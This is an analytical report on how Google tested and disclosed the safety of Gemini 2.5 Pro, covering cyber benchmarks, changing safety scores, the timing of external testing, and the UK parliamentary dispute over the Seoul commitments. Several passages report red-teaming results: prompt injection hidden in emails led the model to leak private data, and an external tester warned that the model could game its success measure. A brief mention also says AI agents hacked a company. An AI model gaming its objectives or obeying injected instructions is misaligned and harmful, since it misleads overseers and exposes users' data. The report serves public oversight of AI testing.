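Google tested for the autonomy level with an older set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. A model that does badly on these can't be ready to run a whole attack alone. But it might still speed up a human attacker in ways the challenges don't cover, so Google built a second benchmark for the uplift level, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. In both sets, "easy" challenges are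 at the level of a college student, "medium" ones a graduate student and "hard" ones an experienced cybersecurity professional.

| Challenges solved | March model | May model | Technical report, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suite, easy | 75 of 76 | Not reported | 74 of 76 |
| Older suite, medium | 10 of 13 | Not reported | 11 of 13 |
| Older suite, hard | 1 of 13 | Not reported | 1 of 13 |
| New benchmark, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
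| New benchmark, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| New benchmark, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The March model crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but Google concluded that it had not reached the level itself, mainly because it still failed most of the hard challenges. The alert meant Google thought a revised model might reach that critical level within "the next few months".

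The alert also meant that Google could no longer assume the March model's successor would stay below the critical level until the next regular round of tests. Google therefore repeated some of the cyber tests on the 6 May version and found that that version had not reached the critical level either. In the other three areas, it relied on the March results.

Google said it was putting a response plan in place that included testing models more often and speeding up its work on mitigations. It didn't name the mitigations or say how often it would test. In the June technical report, Google still said it was putting the plan in place.

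Google published neither the score that triggers the alert nor the score that would count as reaching the critical level, so readers of these documents can't tell how close the model came to that level. This omission became more awkward in June, when the model solved six of the twelve hard challenges, up from four. Google called this "surprisingly high aptitude" and now said the model struggled with "many" hard challenges rather than "most", but it didn't change its conclusion. The conclusion may be correct, but outsiders can't check it against a published standard.

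In the technical report, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts, so "6 of 12" measures what the model can sometimes do rather than what it does reliably. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge in the new benchmark and the other models 10 to 30, so some of its lead over earlier models may come from the extra attempts. Counting any success is the cautious choice for a warning system, since a determined attacker can also try repeatedly.

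### What the 28 April version fixed

The new results met the most important complaint because the public now had findings on dangerous capabilities, in their own section and organised under the Frontier Safety Framework. They also ended the roughly ten-month gap Woodside had pointed out, although users had already had the model for 34 days.

Google only partly answered Wildeford's complaint. Outsiders could now see which tests it had run and many of the scores, but not the thresholds, so they still had to take its conclusions on trust.

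Bankston had asked for the results of red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model to see how easily someone could get past its safeguards. Capability tests measure what the model is able to do. Some of the experts' questions about weapons were adversarial, but Google published only a general description of the answers. It also gave no results from the human red teaming it had listed in the first card.

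Google's June technical report gave actual violation rates, unlike the five scores in the cards. They came from automated red teaming, in which some Gemini models attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and others judged the results. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules on dangerous content at a rate of 24.3%, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Ordinary users who aren't attacking the model should see far fewer violations.

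Google also tested the model against attackers who hide instructions in an email it is asked to summarise. In 500 scenarios, the most effective of three attack methods got the model to leak private information 63.8% of the time. The same method's success rate had been 35.6 points higher against the older model, so Google could fairly claim progress. Still, a business considering connecting Gemini to its email would have wanted these results before June.

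The gap on bias also lasted until the technical report, in which Google disclosed that its models were more likely to make unsupported inferences about lighter-skinned people in images than about darker-skinned people. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018 with such differences in mind, but Google gave no numbers for this one.

As for Bankston's worry about specialised versions, Google DeepMind has since listed separate cards for two Gemini 2.5 variants, Deep Think and Computer Use.

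### Why the scores kept changing

By 9 May Google had also substantially changed three of the five safety scores for the March model, although the model had not changed. The figures below are relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002.

| Measure | March model, 16 April card | March model, 9 May card | May model, 9 May card | Finished model, technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text prompts | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
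| Violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% | −1.87% | −3.5% |
| Violations, image prompts | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Following instructions | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

Google said it had computed the new figures with "new and improved evaluations", so they weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It was updating the prompts and refining the automated grader that checks whether an answer breaks the rules. This is believable, since graders do make mistakes and the changes didn't all favour Google. The March model's result improved on text, worsened on images and instructions, and was essentially the same on the other two measures.

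But the size of the changes shows how little readers could rely on the first card's scores. About four-fifths of the reported improvement on images disappeared when Google changed the test, as did about two-thirds of the improvement in following instructions. Google also didn't print the old scores beside the new ones. Someone who remembered +12.6% for following instructions in April and saw +10.9% for the May model would have concluded that the model had got worse, when on the new test it had improved from +4.3% to +10.9%.

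Google was otherwise quite candid about the new version in the 9 May card. It gave both models' scores on 11 performance benchmarks, and the May model was slightly worse on nine. It was better on the other two, which both test coding, the skill Google had set out to improve. Google also disclosed that it had repeated only the child-safety part of its assurance tests on the May model.

The finished model's image result is the most awkward for Google. The model broke the rules 1.8 points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, whereas in April Google had reported that its new model broke them less often. Google warned that it had updated the two text tests again but gave no such warning about the image test, so a new test may not explain the reversal. After a manual review, Google wrote that the violations were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Most of the real ones came from explicit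 requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for creative writing. Google also suggested that a model trained to refuse less can look worse on automated safety scores, which would mean that some of the extra violations came from making the model more helpful.

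## Was the model tested for dangerous capabilities before release, and by whom?

Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without dating the tests, so outsiders have to infer from its statements which tests it had run by the model's release on 25 March 2025. It had very probably finished its routine internal safety tests. It is much less clear whether it had also run the dangerous-capability tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, because Google implied in April that it had, but in May gave a different reason for its confidence. Google has not disclosed any outside testing before the release, and it gave the model to UK AISI only afterwards.

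### The statement of 2 April

Eight days after the release, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company's pre-release testing had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's own staff run both. The developers use development evaluations throughout training to check the model's progress. Staff outside the development team run the assurance evaluations and withhold the prompts from the developers, who might otherwise end up training the model to pass. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that makes release decisions.

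There is little reason to doubt this part of the statement, because Google uses assurance evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and running them afterwards would defeat their purpose. But according to the June technical report, the baseline assurance tests cover Google's content rules, unfair bias and risks specific to formats such as images, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to help a hacker a great deal.

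The spokesperson didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The omission is suggestive, because a company that had just tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and bioweapons would normally want to tell reporters who were asking about a missing safety report. Still, the spokesperson used the word "including", which didn't rule out other tests. Google also covers assurance and framework tests in a single chapter of the technical report, so the spokesperson may have meant both by "assurance". Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch the next day that safety tests had been completed, but TIME's account of the interview doesn't specify which ones.

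### How the wording changed

The best evidence that Google ran the framework tests before release is the model card of 16 April. Google wrote there that "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities were held prior to release" and included framework evaluations in the list that followed, which, taken literally, means it ran them before release.

The card's list is limited evidence that the testing came before release. The list is loose and also includes the safety council's reviews, so its author may not have checked the timing of every item. The card is also for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", a name Google gave the model only on 4 April, so "release" could conceivably mean that date. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April doesn't have this second problem, because the preview didn't exist yet.

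By 9 May Google had removed the words "prior to release" from the passage and wrote only that it had conducted the evaluations to improve the model and inform decisions. It had also moved the framework tests from the list to a separate sentence in the present tense, which read "we perform testing following the guidelines" of the framework. The edit may have been innocent, because the card now covered two versions of the model, released six weeks apart, and Google had repeated only some of the tests on the second, so the old phrase would have been confusing. But the card no longer contained any claim that the framework tests came before 25 March.

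In the section on dangerous capabilities, Google also gave a new reason for its confidence, writing that its results for Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that the new model would probably stay below every critical capability level. Google would not have needed to rely on the older model if it had already had a full set of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. The sentence seems to explain why Google was comfortable releasing the new model before it had finished testing it. But Google didn't say so outright, and it may have had partial results by then.

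### Why tests of an older model might be enough

The inference from Gemini 2.0 depends on where Google sets its alert thresholds. Suppose, to simplify, that a single number measures a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Let *C* be the critical level, *T* the alert threshold, and *g* the most that ability can grow before Google's next round of tests. Google then needs to set the threshold so that:

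*T* + *g* ≤ *C*

If the last model tested scored below the alert threshold *T*, any model built before the next round of testing should score below *T* + *g*, and therefore below the critical level *C*. For example, if the critical level is 100 and scores can grow by at most 30 between rounds, the threshold is 70. A model that scored 65 would not set off an alert, and its successor could score at most 95. Google could then release that successor without testing it and still be confident that it was below the critical level.

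This is a reasonable way to run a testing programme, because a developer produces many versions of a model and running every test on each one would be slow and expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came only 48 days after the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released on 5 February.

The weak point is *g*, because nobody knows in advance how much better the next model will be. Google therefore has to assume that progress is fairly smooth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, calls this assumption "approximate continuity". *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a critique of the paper, accepts several of its other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell".

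A reader commenting on *On Google's Safety Plan* said that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been fairly abrupt jumps. A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied that the approach was meant to handle even larger jumps, and that a release that looks like a big jump to users may have looked continuous to its developer. Another commenter found the assumption reasonable but too uncertain to support a safety case.

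The reply is good if the developer tests the versions in between. A company that measures its model every few weeks during training will see a dangerous ability developing. But if Google tested Gemini 2.0 for dangerous capabilities and didn't test again until after it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had no measurements in between, so the jump in these capabilities was as large for Google as for its users.

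Google addresses this problem by running extra tests when there is an exceptional jump in capability. That is sensible, but it makes the reliance on Gemini 2.0 harder to defend here. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro by advertising how far ahead it was. In the technical report, Google wrote that it had run its full suite of framework tests because the model "showed marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro, and that it had chosen the model for external testing because that programme concentrates on the largest capability jumps. So Google thought the jump was big enough to call for new tests. The improvement was visible in ordinary benchmarks by launch day, so Google could have run those tests before opening the model to the public.

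The Gemini 2.0 results were also a weaker basis for judging some risks than others. Google had "significantly improved" its tests for deceptive alignment after using them on Gemini 2.0, and it warned that the two models' results were not comparable. A reassuring result on the older tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the new model would have done on the harder ones. On the new cyber benchmark, Google left out five challenges when it reported Gemini 2.0 Pro's results. Outsiders couldn't have checked the inference in March anyway, because Google had published no dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.0 by then.

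Google softened its description of the testing method in June. In the May model card, it wrote that if a model stays below an alert threshold, "we can assume" that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. In the June technical report, it wrote that those models are "unlikely" to reach that level. It also wrote that it runs extra tests when it sees or anticipates exceptional progress, and it removed the sentence about Gemini 2.0 giving it confidence.

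Google's September 2025 revision of the framework still described early-warning evaluations as "core" and added broader assessments in which the company explicitly decides whether a model's risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### What the cyber alert shows about the method

Gemini 2.5 Pro later crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but this doesn't prove that Google was wrong to rely on the older model. Google had predicted that the new model would stay below the critical level, and by its own account the model did. The safety buffer is meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the critical level.

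But the alert shows that one generation of progress used up some of the buffer. Google hasn't published the scores for the threshold or the critical level, so outsiders can't tell whether its prediction held by a wide or a narrow margin.

Late testing can also delay a company's response to a risk. Google has never disclosed whether it learned of the alert before or after it released the model on 25 March. If it learned afterwards, it began its response plan later than it could have, while the public was already using the model. If it knew beforehand, it released the model anyway and didn't mention the alert in the model card of 16 April. The framework allowed the release, because an alert alone doesn't block one.

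Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence safety and alignment, argued in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the safety community should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations. He wants it to build up expert oversight, speed up AI governance and do practical research instead.

This view has some merit for dangers inside the company, where staff use the model and thieves may try to steal it, because tests on a regular schedule can catch those dangers whatever the release date. But the danger of public misuse begins at release. Help with cyberattacks is one such risk, and it was the only area in which the model set off an alert.

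### Unfinished tests, or a policy of waiting?

Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. He said Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, or it might have finished them but had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

The statement of 2 April and the sentence about Gemini 2.0 are both consistent with unfinished testing, as is the gap between the first card and the framework results. Google published the card on 16 April and the results on 28 April. The model's label and audience didn't change in any important way in between, so a policy based on the stage of release can't explain those 12 days. The obvious explanation is that the results, or at least the write-up, weren't ready.

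Google was still working on the tests after that. Between 28 April and 9 May, it replaced the March model's deceptive-alignment results with results from new versions of the tests. This doesn't prove that the original tests were late, since a company can improve a test after finishing it.

Some evidence also suggests that Google was following a policy. Gülen reported that Google publishes its reports only after a model leaves the experimental stage, and that it keeps some dangerous-capability findings for a separate audit. This fits the first card, in which Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". So before Bankston criticised the card, Google already planned to publish at least some of these results. It eventually put them in the card itself, and by 9 May it had removed the promise of separate reports from the introduction.

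Google's conduct makes most sense if both of Bankston's explanations are partly true. The five safety scores in the first card came from development evaluations, which the spokesperson had said Google conducted before the release. A habit of publishing late can explain why Google waited 22 days to publish such scores, but unfinished testing can't. For the framework results, unfinished testing is the better explanation, though the evidence is circumstantial. Google could settle the matter by publishing the test dates.

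### Who outside Google tested the model?

Google was slow to disclose who else had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did so in pieces.

| Date | What Google disclosed about external testing |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nothing, when Fortune asked whether the UK and US government institutes had evaluated the model |
| 16 April 2025 | Nothing in the first model card |
| 28 April 2025 | That it used "third party external testers", without naming them |
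| June 2025 | How the external testing worked and some of the findings, still without names |
| August 2025 | The names of four testers, and that UK AISI got the model only after 25 March |

Nolan and Kahn of Fortune asked whether Google had submitted the model to UK AISI or to its American counterpart, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. The spokesperson's statement didn't address the question, although Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models and a yes would have been unremarkable.

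Google first mentioned outside testers on 28 April, and the surviving wording in the 9 May card is brief. Google wrote that it tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks internally and through third parties, and that the third parties cover chemistry. It used the present tense, so it may have been describing its usual practice rather than work already done on this model.

According to the technical report, Google let a small set of independent groups test the model for "a number of weeks" and paid them for their time. The groups designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently. They had black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but couldn't examine the model's inner workings. They used AI Studio, Google's public website for developers, and could turn the safety filters down or off as far as AI Studio allows. They seem to have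 had much the same access as an ordinary developer, but more time and expertise.

Google wrote in the report that the external groups had access to "Preview 05-06", the updated model it released on 6 May, six weeks after the original. Tests of that version can't have informed the decision to release the March one. Google added that the groups didn't test the final candidate for general availability either. Both the March model and the finished product were closely related to the version tested.

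An outside group may have tested an earlier version before 25 March. Google wrote that its external programme had tested "early versions" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it mentioned external testers on 28 April, before the May model was public. But the only early version it identified is the May preview. Google was also under criticism for releasing the model too hastily, so it would have had good reason to mention any outside tests from before the release.

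Google disclosed the names in August, when it answered questions from TIME about the parliamentarians' letter. A spokesperson said that Google had shared the model with UK AISI and with a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google said UK AISI received the model only after the public release. It did not give TIME an exact date for UK AISI or any dates for the other three.

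The same spokesperson told TIME that Google's models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This can be literally true, because Google kept developing the model until June. But a reader would easily think UK AISI had checked the model before the public could use it, and it had not. Whether the late access broke the Seoul commitments depends on their exact wording. It did mean that UK AISI could influence later versions of the model but not the decision to release the first one.

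### What the testers found

Google has published only its own summary of the external findings, in the technical report. One group tested whether the model would deceive its users, scheme or sabotage other AI systems. It found the model about as capable of scheming as the other models it had evaluated, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that way. But it warned of smaller harms, such as the model gaming its measure of success instead of doing the task properly.

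Another group had experts in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics act as attackers and use the model to draw up a plan with limited time and resources. The group then graded whether the science and logistics would work. The model often gave accurate help with experiments, but the steps were too general to help an attacker. The group that examined radiological and nuclear risks also found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on.

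The cyber testers built simulated company networks with realistic weaknesses. They concluded that the model was capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their conclusions agree with Google's own results, but Google gave no scores from these tests. Google also described what testers looked for in two other areas, but not how well the model did. These were attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, and harms to society such as radicalisation.

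Google's staff also made the final judgment on how serious the findings were. The groups handed over their analyses and raw data, and Google DeepMind's experts then rated the severity of the outputs and noted whether any crossed a critical capability level. Developers normally make their own assessments, but readers can't compare Google's ratings with the testers' views because Google didn't publish the testers' reports.

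Google also hasn't said which of the testers it named to TIME produced which of these findings. Apollo Research is well known for testing AI systems for scheming, so it probably ran the tests of deception and sabotage, but Google hasn't confirmed this. UK AISI may not have contributed to the published findings, because Google wrote in the technical report that its testing groups "included civil society and commercial organizations" and didn't mention a government body. In its background paper on the letter, PauseAI complained that none of the reports Google published up to June had named the testers or stated whether governments were involved.

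Later statements haven't filled these gaps. In December 2025, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". They again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing the company's models, including the newer Gemini 3, but gave no dates or results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the four testers appears to have said publicly when it tested the model for Google or what it found.

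UK AISI's silence here does not suggest anything unusual. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models and shared the results mainly within government and with the companies concerned. Raconteur's undated article *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had published performance tests for only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

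The institute's private findings may well have been unflattering. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Gemini. The article doesn't specify which version of Gemini, so it may or may not have been Gemini 2.5 Pro.

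## What did the parliamentarians' letter allege, and how did Google and the UK government answer?

In the spring of 2025, complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro came mostly from AI policy specialists and the journalists who quoted them. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in June and had taken the complaint to dozens of parliamentarians by the end of August. Google responded by disclosing when UK AISI had received the model, but the government never said whether it thought Google had kept its safety commitments.

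### The protest in King's Cross

On Monday 30 June 2025, PauseAI supporters held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross, London. The group called it its biggest protest yet. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline PauseAI published beforehand, predicted more than 100 attendees. PauseAI's sign-up page lists 129 people as having gone, though this may count registrations. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, had protested in the area two years earlier with one other person.

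PauseAI UK scheduled the protest for the day after a weekend conference that brought its supporters to London. In *PauseCon London 2025*, its invitation to the conference, the group said it hoped the protest would attract "the attention of the public, the media and British politicians".

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* gives the group's goal as a moratorium on frontier AI development, but the protesters asked Google only to publish timely reports on its pre-deployment tests. PauseAI accepted that current models weren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are low, nobody will be able to hold them to those promises when the risks are high. Google therefore can't answer this argument just by pointing out that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical capability level.

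Some protesters were less restrained, including one who had flown in from Philadelphia and told Loubser that AI would "kill you and your kids". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. The spokesperson didn't mention the Seoul commitments, which were the reason for the protest.

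### What the minister told Parliament

Before the protest, on 24 June, an MP asked Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, whether he would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, answered on 2 July, according to Parallel Parliament. Also on 2 July, Kyle received a more specific question about what assessment he had made of Google's compliance "in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model". Clark repeated her first answer word for word on 7 July.

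According to Parallel Parliament, she said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said UK AISI was talking to all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their safety frameworks into practice. She added that the government welcomed Google's "recently published framework", which gave priority to the risk of deception, and the company's plans to publish safety cases.

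Clark didn't mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or assess what Google did. The discussions were about frameworks in general, and it is possible to expect a company to keep a promise while thinking that it has broken it.

Clark's praise for the framework was also irrelevant. She presumably meant version 2.0, which Google DeepMind published seven weeks before it released the model, so it isn't evidence of how the company handled that release. Version 2.0 also contains no promise to publish safety cases. Clark may have had another plan in mind, but she didn't identify one.

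An MP had also asked what steps the government was taking to make all the Seoul signatories honour their commitments. In her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark repeated the expectation but not the praise for Google, and the only step she mentioned was the discussions.

The government could easily have said more. UK AISI is part of Clark's own department, so the department could find out whether and when the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. The MP hadn't asked about this directly, but it was an obvious place for any assessment to start. Google told the public more than seven weeks later.

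A charitable explanation for Clark's caution is that UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation to see their models, and publicly accusing Google of breaking its word might have made that cooperation harder to get. But Clark did not give this reason. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister answering such questions, declined to say which other companies had given UK AISI their latest models before release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said the government gave no "running commentary" on testing, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Those sensitivities might justify silence about UK AISI's work, but they wouldn't have stopped Clark from commenting on Google's reporting, since the dates were public.

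### Who signed the letter

PauseAI UK organised the open letter of 29 August and sent it out under its own name and address. Its volunteers emailed their own MPs to ask them to sign. The letter's three demands are word for word the ones PauseAI had published for the June protest, so the parliamentarians were largely endorsing a text that campaigners had written. This is common with open letters and doesn't make the allegations less accurate.

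TIME and Nolan both reported 60 signatories. PauseAI UK now lists 63, presumably because three more people signed later.

| Institution | Signatories |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 MPs |
| House of Lords | 20 peers and 2 bishops |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 members |
| Senedd (Welsh Parliament) | 7 members |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 members |

The letter's 63 signatories, described in headlines as "60 UK parliamentarians", included only 14 of the 650 MPs, or about 2%. Another 27 sit in devolved legislatures, where they can't put questions to the UK technology secretary. The signatories came from many parties but made up only a small share of the large parties' parliamentarians. The 14 MPs included all eight who then sat for the Green Party and Plaid Cymru, and only three from Labour, the governing party.

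The signatories with relevant experience include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a prominent digital rights campaigner. Kidron made the most precise case for the letter in a statement published with it. She argued that voluntary promises only work if they are transparent, and that people need to know who tested a company's model and when.

The letter doesn't ask for a pause in AI development, so a signature on it isn't evidence that the signatory supports PauseAI's larger goal.

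### The allegations

The main charge concerns paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks of their models. The signatories also cited Google's promises to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be publicly transparent about the process. They made four complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro:

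- Google published no safety evaluation report when it released the model on 25 March.
- A month later it published only a "minimal" model card, without substantive detail about external evaluations.
- It refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in testing.
- It could not escape its obligations by calling a publicly accessible model "experimental".

The signatories exaggerated slightly in two places. The card came after 22 days, not a month, and "refused" is stronger than the original reporting. Fortune (2025) wrote that the spokesperson's statement "failed to address" questions about the UK and US institutes. Still, Google had left a direct question unanswered for more than four months by the time the letter came out, so the difference between refusing and failing to answer is small.

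A more serious weakness is that the letter's account ends in April. It mentions neither the dangerous-capability results nor the technical report, both of which Google had published by 29 August. PauseAI covered both in its background paper and complained that neither mentioned government testing. Including that complaint would have strengthened the letter by showing that Google had passed up several chances to address the question.

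PauseAI was also more precise about the alleged breaches in its background paper. It accused Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII by not stating whether governments were involved. The letter describes both as a "failure to honour" the commitments. Whether Google broke either one depends on the exact wording, but the two charges need different evidence, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

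In June PauseAI had also accused Google of violating its White House and G7 pledges, at least in spirit. The letter mentions neither pledge. That is understandable from British parliamentarians, whose government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, but the White House pledge was Google's most explicit promise to publish safety reports.

To show what was at stake, the signatories also reminded Hassabis that he had said artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years, and they cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as estimating at least a 10% chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. These forecasts explain why the signatories cared about a late document, but they have no bearing on whether Google broke a promise.

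### The three demands

The signatories asked Google DeepMind to:

1. define deployment so that it covers any publicly accessible model
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models
3. state clearly, for each release, which government agencies and independent organisations are involved in testing, and exactly when they do it

The second demand would require Google to announce a timetable, but not to publish a report on release day, so Google could have met it by promising each report within six months. The third demand is much tougher. Paragraph VIII, as the signatories quoted it, covers "how" outsiders are involved, which doesn't obviously include names or dates. But readers need dates to tell whether an outside test could have influenced a release. If Google had followed this practice in March, the public would have known from the start that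 UK AISI didn't yet have the model.

### Google's answer

In a press statement on 29 August, Google DeepMind said it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders checked its models. Nolan reported that the company also stood by its testing and reporting processes. In its reply to TIME, the company named four outside testers, including UK AISI.

| What the signatories raised | What Google said in August |
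|---|---|
| No safety report at release | Nothing specific |
| Little detail about external evaluations | Named four testers, but gave no findings |
| Silence about UK AISI's role | UK AISI received the model, but only after the public release |
| "Experimental" label is no excuse | Nothing |
| Demand for a definition of deployment | Nothing |
| Demand for a timetable for reports | Nothing |
| Demand for testers and dates for every release | Names for this model, no exact dates, and no promise about later ones |

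The disclosure about UK AISI answered the question that journalists had asked in April, but it also helped Google's critics.

On everything else, Google mostly answered a complaint about reporting with a statement about testing, as it had in April. It also claimed to be fulfilling the Seoul commitments but gave no reasons, so outsiders can't judge that claim. It may have thought that an experimental release didn't count as deployment, that its own tests were enough, or that its June technical report had satisfied paragraph VIII.

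Hassabis does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, which ends by saying that the signatories "await your response and concrete actions". He may have written to some of them privately.

### Labour's promise to require disclosure

Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, Kyle, who later became technology secretary, told the BBC that the party would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, so that AI companies would "have to release all of the test data". That meant sharing the data with officials, according to National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government*. Companies would also have to tell the government if they planned to develop AI systems above a certain level of capability, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s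 plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

Kyle repeated the promise at London Tech Week that June. He said Labour would legislate to make frontier laboratories "release their safety data" and would put the UK's AI safety institute on a statutory footing (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). Labour's manifesto then promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models.

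Kyle's law might not have prevented the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If companies had to share test data only with officials, the government would have known more in March 2025, but the public might still have had no model card. Kyle said in June that the aim was to legislate "the standards that are already in the voluntary code". Since the Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report on a model, a law that copied them wouldn't have set one either. But it would have given somebody the job of deciding whether Google had complied, a question Clark avoided.

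By July 2025 Labour had been in office for a year without passing such a law. TIME noted that the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. On 8 July, the day after her answer about Google, Clark told an MP who had asked about mandatory pre-deployment testing that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver on its manifesto commitment, according to Parallel Parliament. In October another MP asked about the effect of making such testing compulsory. Narayan's reply, also in Parallel Parliament, didn't mention legislation and said that UK AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers.

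### What Parliament and PauseAI did next

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had signed the letter, secured a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. In his opening speech, he called for an AI bill and warned that UK AISI relied on companies' goodwill (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare and encouraged all MPs to read the group's briefing. Ben Lake, another signatory, called for a global ban on developing superintelligence until people could understand and control it. Neither speech mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro or the letter to Hassabis.

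Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who hadn't signed the letter, said she had asked parliamentary questions about companies' transparency on safety and did not "completely agree with the Government that AI companies are conforming with international agreements". She wanted a timetable for a bill and asked whether it would require evaluations of frontier models before release. Narayan replied that the government did not "speculate on legislation". In his speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025), he praised UK AISI's work with developers but didn't respond to her point about international agreements.

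In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that Google DeepMind would give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models under a new partnership (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This access could help the institute see models sooner, but it would depend on an agreement with the company rather than on a law. Later that month she said that many of the partnership's commitments were still in their early phases (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

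On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups led a march through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. This time the protesters wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause in development, PauseAI UK's larger goal, and not just a timetable for safety reports.

Voluntary commitments came up again in Parliament that September, after OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements, and requested a reply by 18 September.

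## Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google probably fell short of one Seoul commitment, paragraph VIII, in which companies promised to explain how outsiders help assess their models' risks. The case that Google broke the other clauses is weaker, largely because they contain few measurable promises. Nobody is responsible for ruling on this, so the answer depends on how a fair reader would interpret the text.

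Four passages matter in the text that AGORA preserves.

| Passage | What the companies promised | Limits on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | To report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | None stated |
| Paragraph I | To assess a model's risks, including before deploying it, and to consider results from internal and external evaluations | Evaluation results count only "as appropriate" |
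| Paragraph VII | To be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I–VI | Exceptions for added risk and for sensitive commercial information |
| Paragraph VIII | To explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing risks | None stated |

The text doesn't mention model cards, and none of these passages sets a deadline. Paragraph VIII also doesn't specify whether a company must explain outsiders' role for each model or can describe its usual practice once.

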